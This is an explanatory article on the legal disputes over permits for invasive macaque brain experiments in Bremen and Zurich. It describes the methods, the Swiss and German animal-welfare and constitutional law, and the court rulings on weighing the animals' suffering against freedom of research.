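# Macaque brain research and the law: the Bremen and Zurich permit disputes

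## The experiments, the permits and the law in both countries

The Bremen and Zurich permit disputes concern whether a public authority may refuse neuroscientists permission to experiment on the brains of living macaque monkeys because the animals' suffering outweighs the knowledge the researchers hope to gain. In the German city-state of Bremen, the health authority refused the neuroscientist Andreas Kreiter a permit in 2008 and finally lost the case in 2014. It refused him again in 2023, but judges have since let his work continue provisionally. In Zurich, two researchers obtained permits for two primate experiments in October 2006 and lost them four months later. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld that outcome in 2009, which disappointed the Zurich universities, according to the NZZ newspaper report *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* ("Monkey experiments remain banned", 2009).

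In the learning experiment, one of the two Zurich projects, awake monkeys were to solve visual tasks while electrodes recorded from their brains. This closely resembled the work in Bremen. The other project, the circuits experiment, involved only anaesthetised animals.

### How the experiments work

The Bremen administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2010) described Kreiter's method in its judgment on his 2008 application. A new monkey first gets used to the building and the staff. Surgeons then operate on it under anaesthesia. They place a small ring, called a search coil, in the eye so that researchers can track where the animal looks. They fasten a metal bolt, the head holder, to the skull and set lidded recording cylinders into the bone, through which electrodes or fine pipettes can later pass into the brain. The taz newspaper article *Ende der ungeliebten Affenforschung* compares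 the cylinder to a chimney cemented on to the head, and its daily cleaning to brushing one's teeth.

Training and preparation can take more than a year. The monkey learns to sit in a primate chair, which restrains it, while the bolt keeps its head still because head movements would distort the measurements. It first learns to keep its gaze on one point, then moves on to harder tasks, such as letting go of a button when a particular image appears. It gets a little liquid for a correct response.

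Monkeys work for that reward, drops of liquid, because researchers limit their free access to water, a method called fluid control. The Bremen monkeys normally work from Monday to Friday and on those days drink only what they earn. A session ends when the animal loses interest, which the researchers take as a sign that it has had enough. The staff give it more on days off, and about half of the week's liquid comes from work and half from the free days. They reduce the free-day ration until the animal is willing to work. Kreiter told the authority that his monkeys learn, as they would in the wild, that they can meet a certain need only in certain situations, and that they are never dehydrated. The authority described the routine as repeatedly taking away a vital resource.

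During the task, the researchers lower electrodes through a cylinder and record nerve cell activity. After finishing at one site, they may implant further electrodes or cylinders. At the end, possibly after several years, they kill the animal and examine its brain tissue to check the measurements. Kreiter's project also includes recordings under anaesthesia, magnetic resonance scans and injections of tracers that mark nerve connections. In 2008 he asked for 21 more macaques and 75 rats. In 2023 he asked to keep the monkeys he had, of which there were 16 by 2026, and to add ten.

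The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, Bundesgericht (2009), described a smaller and shorter version of the same set-up in its judgment on the learning experiment. The researchers would implant a head holder and a recording chamber in each of four rhesus monkeys in two operations. The monkeys would train for 3 to 12 months and then work for a year in sessions of two and a half to three hours, with a limit of four hours. Each monkey would see two vertical lines on a screen, the lower one shifted slightly to the side, and pull a lever to indicate left or right. It would get a few drops of diluted fruit juice for a correct answer. The monkeys would have no free access to water on working days, though an animal that had not earned enough liquid would get extra some hours later. Each would spend about one and a half to two years in the experiment before the researchers killed it to locate the recording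 sites in the tissue.

For the circuits experiment, the same two researchers wanted to use 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 rhesus monkeys. Bundesgericht (2009), in a separate judgment of the same day, explained that they aimed to find out whether the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that only mammals have, has the same wiring plan in all mammals. The monkeys would not have worked for juice. Some animals would die after a three-hour operation to remove brain tissue. Others would lie under anaesthesia for 24 to 72 hours while electrodes measured their nerve cells, and then die. The rest would receive tracer injections, wake up, and go back under anaesthesia 1 to 14 days later for one of the other two procedures.

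### What electrodes can show

An electrode in the brain tissue can record the electrical impulses of a single nerve cell at intervals of thousandths of a second. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the usual method for studying brain activity in healthy people, tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the nerve activity by seconds and reflect many thousands of cells at once. Electrodes on the scalp are fast enough, but they register the summed signal of very large groups of cells. A scan can therefore show that a region of the visual cortex becomes busier when a person pays attention to something, but not which cells changed their firing, or how. The Zurich learning experiment depended on recording single cells, since the researchers wanted to find where in the visual cortex the improvement arises and what individual cells do to bring it about.

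Reviewers of the Bremen experiments have consistently found that no other method could replace the invasive ones for Kreiter's questions. The specialist members of an expert panel reached this judgment about non-invasive methods in 2007. A year later, a unit of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment that evaluates alternatives to animal experiments wrote that imaging could not yet replace single-cell recordings, although it advised dropping fluid control and rewarding the monkeys in some other way. The institute again found no alternative in October 2023, and by May 2025 the health authority also accepted this, as Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026) noted in its latest order on the dispute. The agreement covers only the questions Kreiter asks, and the parties remain far apart on whether those questions are worth asking or whether other research would do more for patients.

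Kreiter says he uses monkeys rather than rats because the brains of Old World monkeys resemble the human brain closely enough, the earlier findings he builds on come from macaques, and macaques can master demanding tasks. Under German rules on laboratory animals, researchers must give such reasons because basic research (research into how something works, without a set application) may involve primates only if no other species will do.

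### Who advises and who decides

In Germany anyone who wants to experiment on vertebrates needs a permit, which the authority must grant if the application meets the conditions in the Animal Welfare Act. In Bremen the senator for health, a minister in the city-state's government, decides. Every institution that experiments on animals must have an animal welfare officer and an animal welfare committee, as the University of Bremen's *Animal Testing in Research and Teaching* explains. The officer gives an opinion on the application, and then the animal experimentation commission, an expert body that advises the authority, makes a recommendation. In 2008 the commission's members split three to three, and the chair's vote tipped the recommendation towards a permit with conditions. In 2023 the commission again recommended approval. The recommendation is not binding, and the authority refused the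 permit both times.

An applicant who is refused a permit can object, and in Bremen the objection goes to the senator's own department. The case can then go to the administrative court, the Higher Administrative Court of Bremen and, on points of law, the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig. Permits are issued for a limited time. Kreiter's 2023 application was for five years, and taz's *Tierversuche an der Universität Bremen* reported, citing the authority, that it was the eighth of its kind.

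In Switzerland, the cantons (federal states) issue the permits. An applicant in Zurich applies to the cantonal veterinary office, which passes the application to the canton's animal experimentation commission. The commission is independent of the office, consists of experts and must include representatives of animal protection organisations. It examines the application, recommends approval or refusal, and helps inspect the animals' housing and the experiments. These steps look much like the German ones.

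The difference in Zurich was that a cantonal act of 1991 let the commission, or any three of its members acting together, appeal against a permit. On 19 September 2006 the commission voted by five to four, with two abstentions, to recommend refusing the learning experiment, according to the cantonal judgment on the legal database Omnilex. The vote on the circuits experiment was the same. The veterinary office approved both on 16 October 2006, with conditions. For the circuits experiment, it released only 12 of the 36 monkeys at first and made the other 24 depend on an interim report, according to the second judgment on Omnilex. The commission appealed to the canton's Health Directorate, which revoked both permits for the work on monkeys but let the work on rats and cats go ahead.

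The veterinary specialists and the commission disagreed, and the commission's majority was one vote. The Federal Veterinary Office later asked the Supreme Court to rule for the researchers in the circuits case, while the Health Directorate asked it to dismiss their appeal.

### The harm-benefit weighing and the severity grades

Both countries allow animal experiments only to the extent that they are indispensable, and that word covers two different tests. Swiss lawyers use "instrumental indispensability" for whether a researcher needs animals to reach a given goal, and "final indispensability" for whether the goal is important enough. A project may pass the instrumental test because no other method works and still fail the final one.

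The final test is a harm-benefit weighing, in which authorities compare the animals' expected suffering with the experiment's expected value. German law requires the pain, suffering or harm to be ethically justifiable (*ethisch vertretbar*) in view of the experiment's purpose. An authority has to establish how heavy the burden on the animals is and how much the project matters, then compare the two for the individual case. The Swiss ordinance that governed the Zurich applications required authorities to refuse a permit if an experiment would cause an animal pain, suffering or harm disproportionate to the expected gain in knowledge.

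The European Union's 2010 law on animals in science, Directive 2010/63/EU, requires member states' authorities to carry out a harm-benefit analysis of every project. They must assess whether the expected result justifies the harm, taking ethical considerations into account, and whether the project may ultimately benefit people, animals or the environment. The German condition, which Germany tightened in a 2021 reform, now serves as the national version of this test. The directive did not apply to the Zurich rulings, because Switzerland is not a member of the Union and the rulings are older than the directive.

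When German authorities weigh an experiment's suffering against its importance, they grade the suffering but have no official grades, such as "small" or "great", for the importance. The one threshold is that an experiment must be of outstanding importance if vertebrates are likely to undergo considerable pain or suffering that lasts or recurs.

Switzerland and the EU both officially grade the severity of the animals' suffering. The Swiss scale runs from 0 (no burden) to 3 (severe burden). The EU directive has four classes: non-recovery, mild, moderate and severe. "Non-recovery" means the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes up, so most of the animals in the Zurich circuits experiment that were to die without waking would fall into this class. The directive's grade depends on the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience after researchers have used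 every suitable technique to reduce them. In both countries, officials make this forecast before the experiment begins.

The severity scales in both countries cover more than pain. In German law, suffering includes any impairment of well-being that goes beyond discomfort and lasts for more than an insignificant time, and the EU directive adds fear. The newer Swiss Animal Welfare Act (Fedlex, 2008), which replaced the one that applied in the Zurich cases, also counts humiliating an animal or using it excessively as an instrument as a burden. In both countries, a severe grade makes a permit harder to justify but does not automatically rule it out.

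### The constitutional clauses

In both countries, the weighing rests on constitutional law. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes the freedom of art, science, research and teaching a basic right. The article has no clause that lets parliament restrict this freedom by ordinary statute, so any restriction needs a basis elsewhere in the constitution. Animal protection had no explicit basis there until 2002, when parliament added animals to Article 20a. That article now requires the state to protect animals and the natural foundations of life, within the framework of the constitutional order.

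Article 20a is a state objective (*Staatsziel*), a constitutional duty that lawmakers, officials and judges must take into account but that gives no one a right to sue. Kreiter can argue in court that a refusal violates his freedom of research, but a right to sue on behalf of animals has to come from an ordinary statute. Bremen was the first German state to pass one, for animal welfare associations. It made no difference to this dispute because, according to taz, the German Animal Welfare Federation could have used it only against an entirely new permit.

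The Swiss Constitution guarantees freedom of research in Article 20. Article 80 makes the federal legislature responsible for animal protection and expressly includes animal experiments. Article 120 deals with gene technology outside the human body, but its second paragraph contains the phrase that made the Zurich cases famous, the dignity of the creature (*Würde der Kreatur*). This is the principle that living beings have a worth of their own that people must respect.

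As in Germany, none of this gives the animals or their advocates a personal right. *Güterabwägung bei Tierversuchen*, a Swiss legal article of 2011, accordingly treats animal protection as a public interest and a task of the state. It was written for a debate about how authorities should weigh such interests. The cantonal act allowed the Zurich commission to appeal, so opponents of a permit there could challenge it. In Bremen the researcher challenged refusals, and the courts heard the case because he had a right to assert.

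### The two disputes by date

Most of the dates below come from the courts' accounts. DRZE's *Basic research on primates in Bremen*, a summary by a German reference centre for bioethics, covers the appeals up to 2014. The German Animal Welfare Federation, which opposes the experiments, reported the court order of late 2023. Head Topics' *Neuro- und Kognitionsforschung*, a digest of a Der Spiegel article, gives the planned closing date. An interim order settles matters provisionally until the court decides the main case.

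| Date | Place | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 1998 | Bremen | Kreiter receives his first permit | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
| 31 January 2006 | Zurich | Researchers apply for the learning experiment | Bundesgericht |
| 1 February 2006 | Zurich | The same researchers apply for the circuits experiment | Bundesgericht |
| 16 October 2006 | Zurich | Veterinary office grants both permits | Bundesgericht |
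| 26 February 2007 | Zurich | Health Directorate revokes both permits for monkeys | Bundesgericht |
| 22 March 2007 | Bremen | State parliament votes to end the experiments in 2008 | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
| 27 March 2008 | Zurich | Cantonal administrative court rejects the researchers' appeals | Bundesgericht |
| 15 October 2008 | Bremen | Health authority refuses a new permit | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
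| 19 December 2008 | Bremen | Interim order lets the work continue | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
| 11 August 2009 | Bremen | Health senator rejects Kreiter's objection | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
| 7 October 2009 | Zurich | Federal Supreme Court dismisses both appeals | Bundesgericht |
| 28 May 2010 | Bremen | Administrative court annuls the refusal and orders a new decision | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
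| June 2011 | Bremen | Kreiter receives provisional permission until 30 November | DRZE |
| 11 December 2012 | Bremen | Higher Administrative Court rules for Kreiter | DRZE |
| 20 January 2014 | Bremen | Federal Administrative Court rejects the authority's complaint | DRZE |
| 3 February 2022 | Bremen | Administrative court again rules for Kreiter | University of Bremen |
| 13 November 2023 | Bremen | Health authority refuses the application of August 2023 | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
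| Late 2023 | Bremen | Interim order lets work continue past the permit's expiry | German Animal Welfare Federation |
| 17 April 2024 | Bremen | Interim order continues the work, without surgery on new monkeys | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
| 21 May 2025 | Bremen | Health senator rejects Kreiter's objection | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
| 4 June 2025 | Bremen | Kreiter sues | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
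| 2 March 2026 | Bremen | New interim order on the same terms, pending judgment | Verwaltungsgericht Bremen |
| By December 2026 | Bremen | Science senator announces that primate research will end with Kreiter's professorship | taz |
| 31 March 2030 | Bremen | Planned end of the primate research | Head Topics |

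## The researchers' case and Bremen's first refusal, 2008 to 2014

### The argument that a permit is owed

Kreiter argued that the Bremen health authority had to grant him a permit because he had shown that his project met the conditions in the Animal Welfare Act, whatever officials or members of the state parliament thought about experiments on monkeys. The University of Bremen backed him, and the courts eventually accepted most of his argument.

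The researchers' case begins with the basic right to scientific freedom in Article 5(3) of the Basic Law. To protect animals, parliament may require researchers to apply for permits and may set conditions, but it has to set those conditions itself. If an official could still refuse a project that met every condition, scientists would have this right only as long as the official approved of their work.

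In 2008 the Act allowed a permit "only if" the project met certain conditions, which left the authority some room to read it as a general ban on animal experiments from which officials could grant exceptions. Verwaltungsgericht Bremen rejected that reading in 2010. The judges pointed out that the Social Democrats had proposed such a ban when parliament last rewrote these rules, but it did not pass. Parliament had put the words "banned in principle" into the rule on developing tobacco products, so it could have used them for research too. The judges also cited the cantonal administrative court in Zurich, which had taken the same view of Swiss law in March 2008, although it ruled against the researchers there. Applicants have a right to a permit only if their project meets the conditions, which in both countries include the weighing of harm against benefit.

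The harder question was who does that weighing. The Act required an applicant to explain, with scientific reasons, why the experiment was indispensable and ethically justifiable. In 1994 a chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court had limited the authorities to a "qualified plausibility check". They could ask whether the applicant's reasoning was coherent and had a scientific basis, but they could not replace the applicant's assessment with their own. The lawyer Carolin Raspé, in *Zur Tierversuchsgenehmigung und deren gerichtlichen Überprüfbarkeit im Lichte des Art. 20a GG* (2016), an analysis of the Bremen case, wants the authorities to check much more than that. She nevertheless accepts that parliament chose the wording in 1986 to protect freedom of research by limiting the check. The Bremen judges, however, found from the parliamentary papers that members had disagreed on this point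 and never resolved it.

Kreiter objected to a sudden change of standard. His argument did not depend on the narrowest version of the check. He had no objection to the way the authority had examined his earlier applications, when it had looked into alternative methods and once insisted on the purchase of a magnetic resonance scanner. The authority had approved essentially the same project in 1998, 2001 and 2005. In July 2008 the university's animal welfare officer reported that he had never found a breach of the permits and that the housing and care of the animals were exemplary. A vet, required by the authority as a condition of the permit, examined the monkeys every month. Kreiter argued that if the law, the method and the state of the animals were the same as in 2005, a refusal could only be arbitrary.

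### Why the health authority refused

The March 2007 vote to phase out the experiments came before the application. It began as a motion from the governing Social Democrats and Christian Democrats, to which the Greens added the year 2008. After the election that May, the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, and the two parties promised in their coalition agreement to carry out the decision. The motion had also called for a panel of experts to advise on an orderly exit. The panel, made up of four specialists and a scientist from the German Animal Welfare Federation, met in June 2007, and the specialists praised the quality of Kreiter's research.

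The vote gave the health authority no legal ground for a refusal, because the Animal Welfare Act is federal law and a state parliament cannot change it. Neither side disputed that the project had a permitted purpose, that Kreiter and his staff were qualified or that the animals' housing met the rules, and the authority accepted that he could not answer his questions without macaques. The only remaining issue under the Act was whether the project was ethically justifiable.

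The authority wrote to Kreiter on 2 October 2008 that it had considerable doubts on this point and intended to refuse the permit. He replied a week later that the letter gave too few reasons for him to answer it properly, and that officials could not withhold a permit merely by asserting that society's values had changed. The authority refused the permit on 15 October.

The authority refused the permit mainly because of the burden on the monkeys. Kreiter had rated this burden as low, but officials consulted published severity catalogues and rated it much higher, because he had not allowed for the length of the experiments or the effect of several procedures on the same animal. They also gave moral weight to the monkeys' closeness to humans and their capacity to suffer. The project offered mostly basic research, and the officials concluded that this did not justify the burden. The animal experimentation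 commission had recommended a permit by the narrowest possible margin, and the authority stated that it was deliberately departing from that advice.

The health senator rejected Kreiter's objection in August 2009, giving more than 60 pages of reasons. The authority now acknowledged that his research was of considerable importance and would continue to help solve scientific problems. It rated each procedure, such as fluid control, head fixation, surgery or separation from the group, as a moderate burden on the animals, but judged the combined burden over years to be considerable.

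The authority then gave two main reasons for putting the animals first. One was again the change in society's moral views. The other was that the monkeys' suffering was very likely or even certain, while the benefit was not. The authority argued that nobody could say when the research would reach its goal or whether patients would gain anything from it, and that the longer the research took, the more likely it was that another group would find the treatment first.

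The second reason has some force as an ethical argument. Most people would accept definite harm more readily for a likely benefit than for a remote one. Kreiter replied that researchers never know in advance what they will find, so an authority that counted this against a project could refuse any attempt to learn more about how the brain works by the established method. He called this a ban on a whole branch of cognitive research. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the Animal Welfare Act lets officials rate a project lower because it is basic research, which was one of the points the judges decided in 2010.

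### The work continues under interim orders

Kreiter's permit expired on 30 November 2008. He applied for an interim order on 18 November, and the authority had already agreed to tolerate the experiments until the end of the year at the latest. The university applied alongside him but withdrew its application in December.

An applicant for an interim order normally has to show that they are probably entitled to what they are asking for. Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2008) could not yet determine this, because the legal questions were difficult and the court had no adequate expert evidence on the burden on the animals or the value of the research. On 19 December it therefore decided by a balance of consequences, setting aside the likely outcome of the case and comparing the harm of wrongly granting the order with the harm of wrongly refusing it.

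Kreiter estimated that an interruption would put about 1.17 million euros of outside funding at risk, or about 4.2 million including the partner projects. His group included eight doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers, as well as technicians and animal keepers. The judges accepted that staff would leave and take their expertise with them, that current projects would end without results, and that gaps in training and recording would devalue earlier measurements. They considered this damage irreparable even if Kreiter later won.

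The judges weighed Kreiter's interest against the protection of the animals, which also has constitutional rank. If they let the work continue and he then lost the case, the monkeys would have gone through pain, suffering or harm that nobody could reverse. The judges wrote that this weighed heavily but found that his interest clearly outweighed it. He could rely on a basic right, and he had received several permits for essentially the same project. He had also given no cause for complaint for years, including the six years since animal protection had entered the constitution.

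The judges called the damage irreversible on both sides, so irreversibility alone cannot have decided the case. The decision depended heavily on Kreiter's permit history, and the judges expressly contrasted his position with that of a first-time applicant. They limited him to 28 macaques, the average number for 2008, and set the permission to end two months after the decision on his objection. They considered excluding a new subproject on wireless transmission of brain signals, but left it in because it was closely linked to the existing work.

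The judges also asked both sides to use the objection procedure to settle the disputed facts. In February and March 2009 Kreiter and the authority tried to draft questions for a joint expert report on the animals' burden. They failed, partly because they could not agree on whether to compare the monkeys' lives with life in the wild or in captivity. The authority then wrote its own questions and commissioned three opinions, two on the burden itself and one surveying what recognised researchers in the field thought of it. Kreiter did not see any of them during the objection procedure.

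The permission was due to run out on 19 October 2009. That day, Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2009) provisionally extended it until the judges could rule on Kreiter's new application for an interim order. They explained that when a refusal directly affects a basic right, a court must examine the claim in depth even in urgent proceedings, which takes time. Without the extension, Kreiter might have won too late for it to help him. In return, the judges expected him to keep the authority informed about the wireless project.

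Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2010) issued another interim order on 16 June 2010, shortly after the judgment in the main case. The court again weighed the consequences of allowing or stopping the work, because the expert evidence it had asked for in 2008 was still missing. This time the judges held the delay against the authority, which had also never made clear what had changed since it granted the 2005 permit. The order allowed the work until two months after a new decision on the application, or until 30 November 2011 at the latest. DRZE places the order in June 2011, but the document is dated 16 June 2010.

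The Higher Administrative Court issued its own order (1 B 272/11) on 23 November 2011, a week before that deadline. The Bremen Administrative Court later listed it among the decisions in the proceedings Kreiter brought to keep his research going without a break.

### The judgment of May 2010

In April 2010 the administrative court, Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, cancelled a hearing and visited the monkeys instead. The judges looked at the housing and at how a recording session works, along with the parties, the animal welfare officer and two vets. On 28 May the court annulled the refusal (5 K 1274/09), accepting some arguments from each side. Its judgment contains the fullest statement of the law from this phase of the dispute.

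The judges did not accept the narrow version of the researchers' argument, that the authority must take a coherent application on trust. An applicant has to describe the burden on the animals and the importance of the project according to current scientific knowledge. The authority has to work through that reasoning and, where necessary, test it with expert opinions.

However, the judges gave the authority no freedom to decide what "ethically justifiable" means. They treated the phrase as a legal test of proportionality and ruled out any appeal to moral convictions outside the law. They divided the harm-benefit weighing into four steps borrowed from planning law. The authority must actually do a weighing, collect all the relevant points, give each its proper weight, and strike a balance that is not out of proportion to those weights. Planning authorities have some latitude in the last step,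 but the judges denied the health authority any and held that a court may check the balance in full.

The judges also ruled that an authority may not give basic research less weight because it has no concrete use or no date by which it will deliver one. The Act permits basic research alongside medical research, and parliament explained in the 1980s that applied research would hardly be possible in future without it. Even where the Act requires outstanding importance, solving a purely scientific problem can qualify, and there need only be reason to expect such importance, not a high probability of it. This was a clear win for Kreiter on the authority's best ethical argument, though the judges did not claim to have refuted it on ethical grounds. They held that parliament had already settled the question and that only parliament could change the answer.

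For the same reason, the judges refused to recognise an absolute upper limit on suffering. Several legal commentators wanted one, but the Act allows even severe burdens if the expected results are important enough. The judges added that a project of outstanding importance is not automatically lawful, and that the weighing must still be done with particular care.

The authority's decision failed this test on three counts, the first of which was the evidence on burden. None of the experts had seen the monkeys, the laboratory records or the detailed plans, and the authority had given them only general questions. One of them wrote that a reliable assessment would need longer observation and access to documents that officials had apparently withheld. The vet who visited every month had collected about 20,000 items of data on the animals, but nobody had used them. The authority replied that there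 had been too little time and that a short visit would have given only a snapshot. It added that the experts had assumed the best possible conditions in Kreiter's favour and had still found a considerable burden. The judges were not persuaded, since laboratories differ in details that affect how much an animal suffers.

In its reply to the lawsuit, the authority had also argued for the first time that the research was important but not outstanding. It issued a supplementary decision to that effect two days before the judgment, without any expert opinion. The judges held that officials could not substitute their own evaluation for expert evidence.

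The third count was the appeal to changing values. The judges found such values too vague to limit a basic right and added that opinion polls cannot show whether a decision is ethically correct. If society's values have changed, it is up to parliament to amend the Act.

Kreiter still did not get his permit. The judges considered ordering the authority to issue one, because it regarded its own 2005 permit as lawful and could not show what had changed since. They decided against this because they thought freedom of research and animal protection were too important for the case to be settled by assuming, without examining the facts, that an earlier permit had been lawful. They sent the application back for a new decision, with expert evidence on the burden on the animals and the importance of the research, and suggested that the experts also consider whether changes to the experiment could reduce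 the burden. The authority had to pay almost all the costs, because the missing evidence was its responsibility.

### The appeal judgment of December 2012

The case then went to the Higher Administrative Court, which heard it on 11 December 2012 (1 A 180/10). By then the files ran to about 3,000 pages, and presenting the facts took well over an hour, according to *Berufungsverhandlung im Prozess gegen die Universität Bremen*, an account by someone who attended. The court ruled for Kreiter. Raspé summarises the judgment and examines how far authorities and courts may check an application, who bears the burden of proof, and the weighing itself.

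Like the lower court, the judges held that the authority had no discretion and must grant a permit to any applicant who meets the conditions. The experiment's purpose, its indispensability and the project's importance are matters of scientific judgement, so the authority and the courts may carry out only a qualified plausibility check of the researcher's reasons on these points. They must examine in full both the burden on the animals and the harm-benefit weighing itself, because the weighing is a legal decision between two constitutional interests and such decisions are the courts' core task. The judges added that Article 20a has given the weighing a direct constitutional dimension since 2002.

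The 2012 judgment favoured Kreiter more than the 2010 judgment on one point. The lower court had wanted the authority to test his claims about the importance of the research in the same way as his claims about the burden. After 2012, the authority had to accept a plausible scientific account of that importance.

The judges also had several scientific reports before them on the burden to the macaques, and found no considerable or severe burden. In the passages that Raspé quotes, they noted that the experts had seen no signs of such a burden and no harmful deviations in the animals that they could trace to the experiments. According to the University of Bremen's 2014 statement *Experiments Involving Macaque Monkeys*, the court considered the stress on the macaques "merely moderate at the most". The authority has since called this finding outdated, and the evidence on how much the monkeys suffer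 remains in dispute.

The judges briefly found that the project was of outstanding importance, as an expert report had in 2011. They probably did not need to go that far, because the Act requires outstanding importance only where animals are likely to suffer considerably, and the judges had just found that these monkeys did not.

They concluded from these findings that the experiments were ethically justifiable and that the authority had been wrong to refuse the permit. The application had covered 2008 to 2011, so the period was already over when the judgment came.

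Raspé agrees that courts should fully review the burden on the animals and the weighing, but she objects to the limited check on the project's importance, which tests only whether the researcher's account is plausible. She argues that if a court has to accept a plausible account, even a close examination of the weighing will usually achieve nothing. She finds this imbalance hard to defend when animal protection and research freedom both have constitutional rank, and points out that judges depend on experts for questions about animals as much as for questions about science. She also cites the 2010 EU directive, which calls for an impartial evaluation independent of the people involved in the study. In her view, the limited check became untenable once Germany had to apply the directive. The Bremen judges had decided under the older version of the Act, and a 2021 reform changed the wording on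 which the limited check relied.

Raspé's objection is serious for future cases, but it probably did not decide this one. The finding that the burden was moderate at most decided the case, because the authority itself had already rated the research as considerably important. A refusal would have been hard to justify even under the full review that Raspé wants.

### What the Federal Administrative Court decided in 2014

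Bremen wanted to appeal the 2012 judgment to the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig, but the Higher Administrative Court had refused leave to appeal on points of law. The city filed a complaint against that refusal, and the federal court dismissed the complaint on 20 January 2014 (3 B 29.13).

The order was narrower than many accounts suggest. German law allows this kind of appeal if a case raises a legal question of fundamental importance, if the judgment departs from the case law of the highest courts, or if a procedural error may have affected the result. The judges dismissed the complaint because Bremen had not established any of these grounds. They did not hear the appeal itself, take evidence about the monkeys, or weigh the harms and benefits themselves. The dismissal made the 2012 judgment final.

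The University of Bremen announced that the legal dispute over the 2008 application had ended irrevocably, and its rector, Bernd Scholz-Reiter, looked forward to research without further interruption. According to Raspé, Kreiter's permit was valid for another three years from the autumn of 2014. However, the 2014 order settled only the 2008 application and could not bind the authority in assessing the evidence in a later one.

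### Did research freedom simply win?

These rulings do not support the view, which some people take from them, that freedom of research outranks animal protection in German law. In 2010 the administrative court wrote that the two have, in principle, had equal rank since 2002, and that parliament can now limit research for the sake of animals. In 2012 the Higher Administrative Court stated that animal protection can justify restrictions on other constitutional interests, including basic rights. When the authority could not explain its change of mind, the judges in 2010 sent the application back for more evidence, expressly because both interests were so important. They would have had no reason to do this if research simply came first.

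A better version of the claim is that research wins when the facts are unclear. Raspé argues that this happened in 2012. The expert reports did not settle whether the monkeys suffered considerably, and the court resolved the doubt against the animals without commissioning its own report. This fits poorly with the lower court's requirement that researchers describe the burden on the animals scientifically, since one would expect an applicant who fails to make that case to lose.

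Her description may overstate the doubt, though. The passages she quotes concern experts who looked for signs of considerable suffering in the evidence and found none. That does not prove that the monkeys were well, but it is more than an even split between experts. Her claim fits the interim orders better, because in those the judges acknowledged that they did not know who was right, and they let the work continue each time.

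### Were the authorities left with no ethical assessment?

The abstract of *German Animal Welfare Act in breach with Directive 2010/63/EU*, an article in the journal ALTEX, gives a more alarming account of the 2014 order. According to the abstract, the federal judges ruled that authorities had no right to assess whether an experiment is ethically justified and had to approve any application that met the formal requirements. The article reports outrage among animal welfare supporters.

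An authority must approve an application that meets the legal conditions, and one of those conditions is that the experiments are ethically justifiable. The judgment that became final in 2014 requires a full examination of the animals' burden and of how it is weighed. The court carried out that examination itself and concluded that the experiments were justifiable. It could not have reached that conclusion if the law no longer contained the condition. Parliament later rewrote the provisions, but as Verwaltungsgericht Bremen explains, ethical justifiability is still a condition for a permit under the current Act.

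The article's complaint makes more sense as a description of what the authorities lost in practice. They could no longer refuse a permit on the grounds that officials, voters or members of the state parliament found the experiments wrong. Under the 2012 judgment, they also could not question a plausible scientific account of a project's importance. To refuse a permit, they had to show, with evidence that would stand up in court, that the animals suffered more than the applicant claimed. The health authority tried this in 2023, when it refused Kreiter a second time.

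## The case for equal weight and the Zurich rulings of 2009

Like the Bremen judges, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that freedom of research and animal protection have equal rank, but it ruled against the researchers. Under equal rank, an authority must work out how much each interest counts in the particular experiment and then compare the two. Defenders of this approach see this case-by-case comparison as its main advantage.

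### Why neither interest should come first

The best argument for equal weight is that, if research always came first, the severity of the animals' suffering would not matter. An authority could still ask whether a scientist needed animals to answer a question, but it would have no reason to consider how much they suffered once the answer was yes.

The Zurich researchers came close to claiming such a priority. They argued that basic research is important enough in itself to satisfy the law, so no authority may also ask whether the results will have a practical use. In *2C_421/2008* (2009), the judgment on the learning experiment, the Bundesgericht replied that this made sense only if nobody had to weigh the expected knowledge at all. Research would then automatically outrank animal protection, which the Constitution does not allow. A permit system would also have little point, because legislators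 introduce permits when someone must check in advance whether an activity will damage other protected interests.

If animals had priority, even a mildly unpleasant experiment with a good prospect of leading to a cure would be unlawful. But the Swiss parliament chose to limit animal experiments to what is indispensable, not to ban them.

Experiments also differ too much for one ranking to suit them all. Researchers in Switzerland used 731,883 animals in 2008, according to *Tierversuche* (2010), the lawyer Franziska Sprecher's commentary on the Zurich rulings. Officials classed about 37 per cent of the experiments as causing no burden and 2.1 per cent as severe. Severe experiments include those in which an animal is left to die of an infection rather than put down early. The government told parliament in 1989 that judging individual experiments takes specialist knowledge and that workable general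 criteria would be hard to write. Parliament therefore left the weighing to the authorities.

An obvious objection to weighing the interests is that no unit measures both a monkey's thirst and a finding about the visual cortex. The government conceded that the authorities would always have considerable discretion, and in Zurich the veterinary office and the animal experimentation commission reached opposite conclusions about the same applications. Giving one interest fixed priority would make decisions more predictable, but only by ignoring the other. An authority that weighs both also has to state what it counted on each side, so that others can challenge it point by point. The Zurich judgments are a good test of this because the judges went through the points one at a time.

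### How the researchers lost their permits

Both applications of early 2006 were requests to continue projects that had run for years at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which belongs to the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. Swiss permits last three years at most, so scientists with longer projects have to reapply. Sprecher reports that the authorities had always approved the institute's primate experiments and that the new applications relied on the same methods. Kreiter was in a similar position in Bremen, where his earlier permits counted heavily in his favour in 2008, but the Swiss judges did not discuss the institute's earlier permits.

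The commission asked three outside experts for opinions, and two of them supported the experiments. A majority of the commission still recommended refusal because they thought that the experiments violated the dignity of the creature and that the burden on the monkeys outweighed the expected benefit. According to the NZZ, the commission had never relied on dignity before.

When the veterinary office approved both projects anyway, the commission appealed to the Health Directorate, the cantonal department that the office belongs to. Six commission members joined the appeal in the learning case and five in the circuits case. On 26 February 2007 the directorate overruled the office.

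The directorate did not dispute that basic research can justify animal experiments, but it required that the results be sufficiently likely to serve human or animal health eventually, perhaps in combination with other findings. The less likely this was, the less the animals should have to bear. The directorate thought it very uncertain that the learning experiment would improve rehabilitation for stroke patients.

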